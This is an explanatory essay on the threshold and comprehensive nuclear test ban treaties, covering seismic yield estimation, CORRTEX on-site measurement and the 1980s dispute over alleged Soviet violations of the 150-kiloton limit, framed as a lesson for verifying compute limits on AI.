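# Threshold and comprehensive nuclear test bans, and what they show about verifying limits on AI

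## What do the two test bans forbid, and why compare them?

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device as an experiment. States have carried out more than 2,000 since 1945, and governments have negotiated over limits on testing since the 1950s. The resulting agreements include a threshold ban and a comprehensive ban. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, allows underground tests with a force of up to 150,000 tons of TNT and forbids larger ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids nuclear explosions of every size.

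The difference matters most to governments checking compliance. They must find out how large each explosion was under the 1974 rule, and whether a nuclear explosion happened at all under the 1996 rule. Both tasks have led to long disputes. People now writing rules for artificial intelligence face a similar choice between setting a numerical limit on the computing that goes into a system and banning certain systems outright.

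### Underground tests and yield

In an underground test, engineers place the device at the bottom of a deep shaft or at the end of a tunnel, surround it with instruments and plug the opening, so that the rock holds in the radioactive debris. The explosion sends seismic waves through the ground, which instruments thousands of kilometres away can record. Other countries learn about the test mainly from those waves.

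The yield of an explosion is the energy it releases, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton (kt) is 1,000 tons. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kt, so the 1974 limit of 150 kt is about ten times that. The largest tests in the atmosphere were far more powerful. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) puts the most powerful American test, Castle Bravo in 1954, at 15,000 kt, and the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961 at about 50,000 kt.

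States test mainly to find out whether a new weapon design works and how much energy it releases. In 1987 the director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, told Congress that high-yield tests shortly before the 150 kt limit took effect had supplied the data to certify the warheads of the MX and Trident II missiles and the B83 bomb (quoted in van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993). States also test to check that existing weapons are safe and reliable, and in July 1992 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that he had restricted American tests to those purposes, at no more than six a year. One effect of a test ban is therefore to slow the development of new weapons, which explains why weapons laboratories and defence ministries have often opposed one.

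### The 1963 treaty and the tests it left legal

Public pressure against testing began with fallout, the radioactive dust that open-air explosions spread over long distances. An American test series in 1954 showed that the danger was much greater than scientists had expected. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history from the Reagan years, describes what followed. In 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that about 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, with on-site inspection, could detect and identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kt. American scientists soon cast doubt on that finding. New data suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the conference had assumed. Calculations also showed that a tester could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more by exploding the device in a huge underground cavity, a technique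 called decoupling.

The Eisenhower administration responded in early 1960 with its own threshold, proposing to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of the ground waves. It was a clever choice of unit because a limit in magnitude applies directly to what the instruments record. A limit in kilotons requires the monitor to estimate yield from the waves, whose strength also depends on the rock around the explosion. The weakness of a magnitude limit is that a tester who muffles the waves can stay within it with a much larger device.

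Both this proposal and a full ban failed because the two sides could not agree on inspections. President Kennedy reduced his demand to seven a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept at most three, and in July 1963 he withdrew that offer. The two sides and Britain then agreed within ten days on a treaty that avoided the dispute by banning nuclear explosions only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the parties signed it on 5 August 1963 and it entered into force on 10 October.

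Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the borders of the testing country. The treaty has no special verification provisions, so each government relied on its own instruments to check compliance. The negotiators had reached a total ban wherever cheating was easy to detect by leaving out underground tests, which were harder to detect. The nuclear powers moved their programmes underground and kept developing weapons. Several large underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders, and the United States and the Soviet Union lodged complaints against each other.

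### How the limit came to be 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty at a summit in Moscow on 3 July 1974. They had hoped for an agreement on strategic missiles but could not get one in time, and they wanted something to show for the summit. Their delegations had written the treaty's text in about three weeks, leaving a blank for the limit on explosive yield.

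Soviet weapons officials first wanted a sliding scale, with one or two explosions a year above a megaton (1,000 kt), three or four of 500 kt, and so on for smaller yields. The American delegation would not discuss specific numbers. The Soviet side also realized that such a complicated scheme would need closer monitoring than Moscow was ready to accept. A single limit was simpler to check.

The American figure went up. Van der Vink and Paine report that the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kt. Nixon proposed 100 kt when he reached Moscow. Overnight, before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150 kt, and Kissinger raised the American offer to match.

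Verification does not explain the change, because seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor a limit at any of the three levels. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kt was most likely chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage in testing larger weapons. Large explosions in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, and testing on Amchitka Island in Alaska, the alternative, raised political and environmental objections, whereas the Soviet Union could presumably go on using Novaya Zemlya, its remote Arctic site. Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for an environmental group, and both wrote as critics of continued testing, so their reading of American motives is not neutral.

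William Hyland, Kissinger's former deputy, gave a Soviet diplomat a different version in 1984. He said the American military began at 600 kt, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister agreed on 200 kt, and Nixon then held out for 150 kt at Kissinger's urging. The two accounts contradict each other on the direction of the bargaining, but in both the American military pushed for a higher number. Nothing physical changes at 150 kt, so a 160 kt test is the same kind of event as a 140 kt test.

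The limit was not due to take effect until the spring of 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested prototypes of new warheads at roughly two to seven times the coming threshold. American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. The limit did restrict later weapons. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, it ruled out testing beyond the "fractional-megaton range", and so reduced the explosive force of new warheads that a state could rely on for a first strike.

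The delay gave the two governments time to negotiate a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which Soviet engineers used for jobs such as making underground gas stores. A peaceful device is essentially the same as a weapon, so exempting peaceful uses would have let either side evade the limit. The companion treaty, signed in May 1976, therefore applies the same 150 kt limit to each individual peaceful explosion. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, both treaties also include what negotiators called the "whoops" clause, under which one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year do not count as violations.

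Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit. Testing continued steadily, with about 220 American and 278 Soviet explosions over the next 14 years. During that time the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding 150 kt. The two countries agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to FAS.

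### The comprehensive treaty and its missing ratifications

In the 1996 treaty, each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The last four words close the gap that had required a second treaty in the 1970s, because a state cannot avoid the ban by calling an explosion peaceful. The text gives no numerical yield limit, although governments have had to work out what zero yield means for experiments that release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy.

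The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the comprehensive test ban treaty but could not reach the consensus its rules require. As IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, the UN General Assembly instead adopted the text by a vote on 10 September 1996. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

The comprehensive ban is still not in force. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors, must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified, then revoked its ratification on 2 November 2023.

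Nearly all states outside that group support the treaty. As of December 2026, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, with Russia no longer counted among the ratifiers. Tonga ratified most recently, on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). The CTBTO, based in Vienna, runs the treaty's monitoring network and formally remains a preparatory commission until the treaty takes effect.

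States have mostly behaved as if the ban applied. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports fewer than 12 test explosions in the past three decades. The network, called the International Monitoring System, already collects data and will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. But Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that on-site inspections will become possible only after the treaty enters into force. He was speaking during an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, where about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection.

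The threshold treaty had a similar delay. Its original protocol called for the two governments to exchange geological data and the yields of past explosions, so that each could calibrate its instruments, but only once the treaty was ratified. The exchange did not happen until June 1988. Under both treaties, states therefore argued about compliance for years without some of the verification tools the negotiators had designed.

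### The bright-line hypothesis

A bright line is a rule whose breach an observer can recognise without judging degree or intent. The bright-line hypothesis is that a comprehensive ban draws such a line and a threshold ban does not, because any test observed under a comprehensive ban is a violation, whereas under a threshold ban the accuser must also prove that the test exceeded the size limit. The idea goes back at least to the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy. Those plans would have reserved dangerous activities for an international authority, so any national effort to carry them out would itself have been a warning sign. The hypothesis combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false.

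One claim is that a total ban calls for less judgement than a threshold. Van der Vink and Paine point out that seismic stations around the world easily detect and identify an explosion as large as 150 kt. Under the threshold treaty, it is therefore rarely in doubt that a test took place, but the monitor has to estimate its yield, which can be disputed. The "whoops" clause also requires someone to decide whether an excess was slight and whether it was intentional, both judgements that a bright line is supposed to exclude. A comprehensive ban removes these questions, but an analyst looking at a faint seismic signal must still decide whether it came from a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake.

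Another claim is that fewer disputes stay unresolved under a total ban. A dispute is unresolved when the accuser maintains the charge, the accused denies it and no evidence settles the matter for third parties. This claim is about the historical record. Even a perfectly clear rule could leave disputes unresolved if the evidence in actual cases is too thin.

The remaining claim is that cheating is harder to hide under a total ban. Under a threshold ban, a cheater can openly prepare shafts, crews and instruments as part of a lawful test programme, and a 170 kt explosion looks much like a 150 kt one. Under a total ban, the preparations alone are suspicious. But a cheater can still choose a very small test, or try to muffle a larger one, in the hope that nobody detects it.

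The two treaties differ in more than the form of their rules, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. The 1974 treaty binds two states, which since 1990 have had the right to measure each other's larger tests on site. The 1996 treaty has signatories all over the world and an international monitoring network, but no inspections yet. If one treaty has a better record, the cause may be monitors' access or the instruments of the period rather than the form of the rule.

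### Why the same choice arises for AI

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is a rule that applies to AI training above a stated number of FLOP, which current laws set at around 10^25 or 10^26. Training compute appeals to regulators for much the same reason that yield appealed to negotiators, because it can in principle be measured and roughly tracks how powerful the result will be. Other proposals would prohibit certain kinds of AI system whatever their size. An inspector enforcing a threshold has to establish how much compute a developer used, while one enforcing a prohibition has to establish whether the developer's system is of a forbidden kind.

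## How is the size of an underground explosion measured, and how exactly?

Analysts estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its seismic waves. They measure the size of a wave at each station, turn it into a magnitude, average the magnitudes and convert the average into kilotons. The conversion to kilotons relies on past explosions with known yields, which for American monitors in the 1970s and 1980s were mostly tests in Nevada. Much of the difficulty in checking the 150 kt limit came from applying a formula based on Nevada tests to explosions in Kazakhstan.

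The kiloton, the unit of explosive yield, is defined by convention. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the technical advisers of the US Congress, measured values for the energy of TNT vary too much to define a kiloton precisely, so American weapons scientists fixed it at 10^12 calories. Soviet scientists used the same figure. The two countries may still have counted yields slightly differently, because yield includes only the energy that an explosion releases promptly, and there was no generally accepted definition of "prompt".

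### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward about equally in all directions. This produces strong compressional waves, in which rock moves back and forth along the direction the wave travels. Seismologists call these P waves, for "primary", because they usually reach a station first. Monitors have relied on P waves most because they pass through the body of the Earth and remain detectable at great distances even when the explosion is small.

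An analyst looks at the first few seconds of the P wave on a recording and measures the largest swing from peak to trough. After a correction for the magnification of the instrument, this gives the amplitude of the ground motion in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The analyst also measures the period, which is the time the wave takes to complete one cycle, typically 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The P-wave magnitude, written m_b, is then:

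m_b = log₁₀(amplitude ÷ period) + distance correction

The distance correction compensates for the weakening of the wave as it travels, so that near and distant stations should calculate the same magnitude. A wave with ten times the amplitude and the same period gives a magnitude one unit higher.

Stations record different magnitudes for the same explosion, because rock under a station can amplify the waves and small geological structures along the path can focus or scatter them. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that single-station magnitudes typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 units. Correcting for each station's known bias reduces this to between 0.1 and 0.15. Analysts then average over many stations, which should lie at a wide range of distances and directions, because structures near the explosion can strengthen or weaken the waves across a whole continent.

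The last step uses a formula of this form:

M = A + B × log₁₀(yield in kilotons) + bias correction

M is the average magnitude. The constant A is the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion at the reference site, and B sets how fast magnitude grows with yield. The bias correction allows for the difference between the reference site and the site where the explosion took place. The United States kept its own values of A and B secret, as van der Vink and Paine note, but seismologists have published others. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give one pair for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and another for Nevada:

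- Semipalatinsk: m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)
- Nevada: m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

An explosion of exactly 150 kt should have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08 at Semipalatinsk, where 2.176 is the base-10 logarithm of 150. In Nevada its magnitude should be 3.92 + 0.81 × 2.176 = 5.68, which is 0.40 units lower.

A monitor has to work in the other direction, from magnitude to yield. Suppose an analyst measures a magnitude of 6.08 for a test at Semipalatinsk and uses the Nevada formula without correcting for bias. The logarithm of the yield is then (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or 2.67, which means about 465 kt, so a legal test appears to be about three times the limit. Subtracting the full bias of 0.40 from the magnitude first gives 150 kt, while subtracting only 0.20 still gives more than 260 kt.

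Small errors in magnitude cause large errors in estimated yield because magnitude rises slowly with yield. Doubling the yield from 150 to 300 kt raises the magnitude by less than a quarter of a unit, which is smaller than the ordinary scatter in readings from a single uncorrected station. An error of 0.1 magnitude units changes the estimated yield by about a third.

### Hot rock under Nevada, cold rock under Kazakhstan

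The Nevada Test Site lies in a geologically young region where plate movements are still deforming the crust. The rock deep beneath it is unusually hot, may be partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy in P waves passing through it. The Soviet site in Kazakhstan lies on old, stable ground, more like the eastern United States. The cold, solid rock there transmits the waves strongly.

American scientists saw the effect in LONGSHOT, a 1965 US test on an Alaskan island with an announced yield of 80 kt. When analysts put its P-wave magnitude into the Nevada formula, they got 300 kt, or 3.75 times the announced yield. With the published Nevada constants, that overestimate corresponds to a magnitude difference of slightly less than half a unit.

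LONGSHOT showed that a correction was necessary outside Nevada but could not give its value for Kazakhstan. Seismologists could have found that value by recording Soviet explosions of known yield, but Moscow had announced very few yields, so they turned to indirect evidence. One source was Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and mostly avoid the hot rock deeper down. If P waves make Soviet tests look much larger than Rayleigh waves do, the difference gives an estimate of the correction.

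Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, compared the yields calculated from P waves and Rayleigh waves for 33 Soviet explosions. With no correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times the Rayleigh-wave yields. A correction of 0.35 units made the two agree for Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic site, and 0.45 worked better for Semipalatinsk. They also cite a separate method that uses arrival times, since hot rock delays P waves as well as weakening them. It gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, with a stated error of 0.02. Another method, based on the mix of frequencies in the waves, gave 0.35, with a possible error of 0.1.

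The choice between a correction of 0.35 and one of 0.45 changes a yield estimate by about a third. With the published constants, a 150 kt explosion at Semipalatinsk would be estimated at roughly 170 kt under the smaller correction and 130 kt under the larger one. Seismologists who agreed that the bias was large could therefore still disagree about whether a particular test was legal.

Rayleigh waves are also an imperfect check. An explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, as a small earthquake would, and this distorts the surface waves. In *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984), Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University dealt with this by relying on explosions at the Kazakh site that had released little or no such stress, and they too found a large bias.

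Later work has found surface waves less reliable than P waves for estimating yield. In *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020) re-analysed explosions in one part of Semipalatinsk and found that the depth of the explosion also affects surface waves significantly. They describe yield estimates from those waves as low quality. But P-wave magnitudes from a fixed network of stations fitted the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well. The P-wave method was sound once scientists could fit it to Soviet yields, but American monitors lacked those yields for most of the life of the threshold treaty.

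Even a single test site can need more than one correction. Ringdal (1989) compared Soviet-published yields with seismic records and found that explosions of the same yield differed by 0.13 magnitude units between the south-western and north-eastern parts of the Shagan River area, within Semipalatinsk, enough to change a yield estimate by almost half. The constants also depend on how the analyst measures magnitude. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives m_b = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield) for the south-western part, using magnitudes recomputed with station corrections. Putting 6.08 into that formula gives about 106 kt instead of 150, so an analyst cannot safely combine a magnitude from one catalogue with a formula based on another.

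Applying a formula from one test site to another remained a problem after Soviet testing ended. *On the Transportability of Ms Versus Yield Relationships* (Patton and Randall, 2014) reports that a surface-wave formula from Nevada gives yields for North Korean tests about twice as large as the P-wave estimates. Seismologists are also still refitting the old data. *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) derives a new relation that allows for errors in the announced yields as well as in the magnitudes.

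### Systematic and random error

A wrong bias correction is a systematic error. It pushes every estimate for a site in the same direction, so more stations and tests do not remove it. Random error varies from one explosion to the next, so it tends to average out.

Calibration reduces the systematic error. The testing country sets off an explosion whose yield the monitor knows or can measure independently, and the monitor records it at the usual stations. The monitor can then compare later explosions in the same area directly with that one, without having to guess how well the rock transmits waves. A site with varied geology needs several calibration explosions.

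Under the 1974 treaty's original protocol, the two sides would have exchanged yields for calibration, but neither could have independently checked the other's figures, as the Office of Technology Assessment points out. A state planning to cheat could benefit by understating its yields. If it declared a 150 kt calibration explosion to be 100 kt, its later tests would all seem about a third smaller than they were.

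Random error shrinks when monitors combine different measurements of the same explosion. Besides P waves and Rayleigh waves, they can use Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust as if through a pipe. If Z methods have independent random errors and each has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is:

F = K^(1/√Z)

Averaging independent errors reduces them by the square root of the number of methods. The square root appears in the exponent because the errors multiply the yield instead of adding to it. Two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 have a combined uncertainty of a factor of 2^(1/√2), or about 1.6. With three such methods, the factor is about 1.5.

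Data from real explosions support the formula. For tests in Nevada, the random uncertainty factor was 1.45 for P waves, 1.74 for Lg waves and 2.13 for seismic moment, a more refined measure of surface-wave strength. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a research arm of the Pentagon, combined the three into a weighted average with a factor of 1.33. Independent errors of those sizes should give the same factor if each method is weighted in proportion to its precision.

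Lg waves were especially useful in Kazakhstan. For four explosions with Soviet-published yields, Ringdal found far less scatter in the Lg magnitudes than in the worldwide P-wave magnitudes. But smaller explosions produce weak Lg and Rayleigh waves, so below about 50 kt a monitor may need stations inside the testing country to record them well.

### What a factor of two offers a cheater

When the two countries signed the threshold treaty, American officials said their seismic estimates of yield were accurate to within a factor of two. As the term was later defined, this means that 95 percent of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield. For a 150 kt explosion, that range is 75 to 300 kt, and about half of the estimates fall between 118 and 190 kt.

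The choice of 95 percent is a convention, and it affects how accurate a method sounds. A factor of 2 at 95 percent confidence describes nearly the same uncertainty as a factor of 1.3 at 50 percent confidence. In 1987 the Defense Department told the Senate that a test estimated at 150 kt might "with 95 percent probability" have an actual yield as high as 300 kt. This made a 300 kt test sound likely, when 300 kt was the far edge of the range.

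A state considering cheating would want to know how likely an illegal test is to pass as legal. The table gives the chances, assuming that the uncertainty is a factor of two, that all of it is random, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| True yield | One test reads 150 kt or less | Three tests all read 150 kt or less | One test reads above 300 kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 50% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
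| 170 kt | 36% | 5% | 5% |
| 200 kt | 21% | 0.9% | 13% |
| 250 kt | 7% | 0.04% | 30% |
| 300 kt | 2.5% | 0.002% | 50% |

A 300 kt test has about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kt or less. For a 200 kt test the chance is about 1 in 5, but the chance that three such tests would all be measured that low is less than 1 in 100. The error can also make a violation look larger than it was. A 300 kt test is as likely to be measured above 600 kt as below 150 kt. Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told senators in 1987 that a test at 300 or 350 kt "could very well look 450 or 500". The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that the range of uncertainty should not be treated as a range in which a state can cheat.

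That conclusion holds best for large violations. A 170 kt test reads below the 150 kt limit more than a third of the time, and a legal 150 kt test reads above it half the time. A government therefore cannot treat every reading above 150 kt as proof of a violation, so a cheater whose test reads above the limit can still escape a convincing accusation. If the accuser waits for a reading above 300 kt, to limit wrong accusations to 1 legal test in 40, a single 300 kt explosion escapes half the time. The last column of the table shows that most 200 kt tests would escape too.

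The figures for three tests also assume that the errors are independent from one test to the next, which they were not at an uncalibrated site. The Office of Technology Assessment says that most of the uncertainty about large Soviet tests came from systematic error, which officials had included in the factor of two. If the random error in Kazakhstan was a factor of 1.45, the same as for P waves in Nevada, the remaining factor of about 1.8 would be common to every test at the site. The chance that three 200 kt tests would all be measured at 150 kt or less would then rise from under 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 11.

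A cheater could exploit a shared error only if it knew the error's direction. If the monitor subtracted 0.1 units too much for bias, every 200 kt test would look like about 150 kt, however often the state repeated it. If the monitor subtracted too little, honest tests would look illegal. Calibration therefore protects honest states from false accusations and the monitor from deception.

### CORRTEX and the case for measuring on site

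In the 1980s the Reagan administration argued that remote seismic estimates were too uncertain and proposed measuring Soviet tests on site. It favoured CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), a method American scientists had developed in the mid-1970s. CORRTEX estimates an explosion's size from the shock wave in the rock immediately around it, before the wave weakens into ordinary seismic waves.

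Engineers drill a second hole parallel to the one holding the nuclear device, typically about ten metres away for a test near 150 kt. They lower an electrical cable down it, past the depth of the device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable as it spreads outward. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their return, which gives the length still intact. As the cable shortens, engineers use geometry to calculate the radius of the shock wave from that length. They time the shock wave's growth from the electromagnetic pulse that the explosion produces.

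A larger explosion drives the shock wave faster. In the simplest version of the method, analysts fit the measurements to an empirical rule called the Los Alamos formula. One published version is:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t ÷ W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius of the shock wave in metres, W the yield in kilotons and t the time in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the formula gives a radius of about 15 metres for a 150 kt explosion and about 17 metres for a 300 kt explosion. Because doubling the yield moves the wave by only about two metres, the position of the cable must be known precisely. For yields near 150 kt, an error of one metre in the cable's distance from the explosion shifts the estimate by about 50 kt. Survey teams use laser or gyroscopic instruments to map the hole's exact path.

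The formula's accuracy also depends on the type of rock. The formula works in the rocks familiar from American tests because there is a short interval when the radius depends little on the material. For a 150 kt explosion, this interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.6 milliseconds after detonation. The formula can fail in dry, loose ground. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a small explosion in alluvium, the loose sediment left by rivers, for which the formula gave about 60 percent of the true yield.

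Analysts also have to choose which part of the record to use. Van der Vink and Paine give the example of Piledriver, a 62 kt American explosion in granite. A 4.5-millisecond stretch of data produced estimates from about 45 to 175 kt, with an average of 110. A narrower stretch of 3.7 milliseconds brought the average to 60 kt, very close to the true yield, but the analysts knew which stretch to use because of earlier tests in similar rock. The apparent yield can also change by a factor of three or four if the device sits at one end of its container and energy flows to the other end. To use CORRTEX reliably, monitors therefore need rules about the container and the hole, and a chance to inspect both.

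In 1986 the administration predicted that CORRTEX would measure yields at Soviet sites to within a factor of 1.3. The prediction covered explosions above 50 kt in rock like that of past American tests, and was based on four experiments in Nevada with the cable in a separate hole from the explosive. Officials often left out the condition about rock when they publicly compared CORRTEX with seismology. They also called CORRTEX a direct measurement of yield, although both methods involve inferring yield from the motion of the surrounding rock.

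Unlike a seismic network, CORRTEX cannot detect an unannounced test. To use it, monitors must know the place and approximate date in advance, drill a hole beside the device and have people at the site for perhaps ten weeks before the test. The method also becomes impractical for small explosions, since for a 1 kt test the cable would have to lie within about three metres of the device.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that seismology could measure yields as accurately as CORRTEX if the Soviet site were calibrated. Combining several kinds of seismic wave would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.5–1.6 without new access to the site. Calibration would reduce it to 1.3 for explosions above 50 kt, which seismologists already achieved in Nevada. Foreign crews would be needed at the site only to measure the calibration explosions with CORRTEX. The United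 States and the Soviet Union tried both methods on each other's tests later that year.

The administration called the study flawed, but according to van der Vink and Paine, the administration gave no technical evidence when a congressional committee asked for it. Van der Vink had directed the study, so he was defending his own work. He and Paine also point to the four explosions whose yields the Soviets had published. The Lg magnitudes recorded in Norway agreed with all four yields to within a factor of 1.3. Four explosions are a small sample, but they were Soviet tests recorded from thousands of kilometres away.

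An uncertainty factor of 1.3 makes large violations hard to hide. If the remaining error is random, a 200 kt test would measure at or below the 150 kt limit only about 1 time in 60, compared with 1 in 5 at the earlier, larger uncertainty. A 170 kt test would still do so about 1 time in 6. Chemical analysis of the radioactive debris is more exact, with an uncertainty of about 10 percent, but it requires access to the site and can reveal how the weapon works. Even this method would put a 160 kt test within the limit about 1 time in 11.

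## Did the Soviet Union break the 150-kiloton limit?

The Soviet Union probably did not break the limit by a wide margin. During the 1980s the US government repeatedly found that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated the limit, and some critics spoke of tests at 300 or 400 kt. Seismologists who published their own estimates put the largest Soviet tests much closer to 150 kt. Evidence that came out after the dispute makes the very large tests hard to believe, but the Soviet Union may sometimes have exceeded the limit by 10 or 20 percent.

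### The first accusations and the 1977 correction

According to van der Vink and Paine, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American seismic network for monitoring test bans, began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kt when the limit took effect in the spring of 1976. The Carter administration protested privately to the Soviet government, which strongly rejected the claims. Between 1976 and early 1985, the United States sent the Soviet Union 13 inquiries about tests that seemed too large and received eight.

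At first, the Air Force applied its Nevada formula to Soviet tests without any bias correction, although Defense Department research in the early 1970s had shown that one was needed. In 1977 the Center's scientific review panel unanimously accepted a correction, but recommended only about half the value the seismic data suggested. Evernden and Marsh put the adopted correction at 0.2 magnitude units, when the evidence for the main Soviet site pointed to at least 0.4.

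The panel wanted to be fairly sure it didn't underestimate the size of Soviet tests. A low correction reduces that risk, but it also makes legal tests near the limit look like violations. The resulting estimates are therefore more useful as a warning than as proof, but the government later based accusations on them.

The largest Soviet tests had magnitudes of about 5.8 just after the limit took effect and about 6.2 in later years. Each row of the table subtracts a different bias correction from both magnitudes, then converts the results into yields using the Nevada formula that Evernden and Marsh published: log₁₀(yield) = 1.25 × m_b − 4.95.

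| Bias correction | Yield at magnitude 5.8 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kt | 630 kt |
| 0.20 (adopted in 1977) | 110 kt | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | 73 kt | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | 55 kt | 175 kt |

Without a correction, even the early tests appeared to exceed the limit. The 1977 correction brought their estimated yields under it, but within about a year the Soviet Union began larger tests that again appeared to exceed it. Whether these later tests appeared to be twice the limit or only slightly above it depended mainly on the correction used.

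### The case for Soviet cheating

The accusations became public in 1982. That May, several senators urged President Reagan to seek ratification of the treaty, and the administration responded by announcing its doubts about Soviet compliance. In March 1983 Reagan said at a news conference that there was "every reason to believe" that numerous violations had occurred. In his January 1984 report to Congress, he acknowledged ambiguities in the evidence but concluded that some Soviet tests were likely violations. Later reports repeated the finding.

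Brian Green's *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group in Washington, gives the accusers' reasoning in detail. Green thought the United States had lowered its standard to fit the evidence. American instruments had shown Soviet tests of around 300 kt, and the Carter administration then adopted a method that cut the estimates roughly in half. Green quotes Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who said that the government had "normalized our criteria" to keep Soviet tests within the limit. Agnew said some tests appeared to reach 400 kt by the criteria in use when the two countries signed the treaty. Green warned that if Washington excused tests at 300 kt, Moscow would be able to test at 600 kt.

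The scientific case for the correction was older than the treaty, although the timing does look suspicious because the correction came only after the awkward readings. In 1965, the LONGSHOT test showed that the Nevada formula could greatly overestimate the size of explosions elsewhere. The government was slow to accept a correction, and the one it adopted was too small.

Green had another argument that did not depend on the size of the correction. Most of the suspicious tests took place at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan. Signals from the same place pass through much the same rock, so analysts can reliably compare two tests there without knowing the exact yield of either. According to Green, the tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were near 150 kt, the later ones were near 300 kt. If the later ones were legal,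 the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the limit, which Green thought "strains credulity".

The Office of Technology Assessment accepts that the yields increased but offers other explanations. Tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. The Soviet Union had also carried out its largest tests at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site, and may have moved its high-yield testing to Kazakhstan some time after the limit took effect. In that case, the Kazakhstan tests of 1976 to 1978 would have been small because the larger ones were still being held in the Arctic.

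Those who accused the Soviet Union of cheating also argued that illegal tests would matter militarily. Officials in the Nixon and Ford administrations had thought that monitors would detect any sustained cheating, and that a single test over the limit would give little advantage. By 1987 the Defense Department disagreed. Its witness, Robert Barker, told senators that most Soviet long-range missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kt, so a violation at 300 to 450 kt could "no longer be dismissed". A test of that size would nearly be a trial of the complete weapon. Green added that the United States, which was keeping to the limit, had to use older warhead designs for its MX and Trident II missiles.

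But the Soviet missiles also provide evidence against the accusers. Evernden and Marsh describe an argument by the seismologist Lynn Sykes about the warheads that the Soviet Union deployed between 1973 and 1976. American intelligence, using sources other than seismology, estimated their yields at 300 to 600 kt. With a bias correction of 0.2, few tests before the limit took effect fall in that range, and five come out at 600 to 800 kt, which matches no known warhead. With a correction of 0.35, those five come out at 400 to 500 kt, as expected if Soviet engineers tested the warheads at full yield. The argument depends on that assumption about full-yield testing, but it supports the larger correction without relying on seismic theory.

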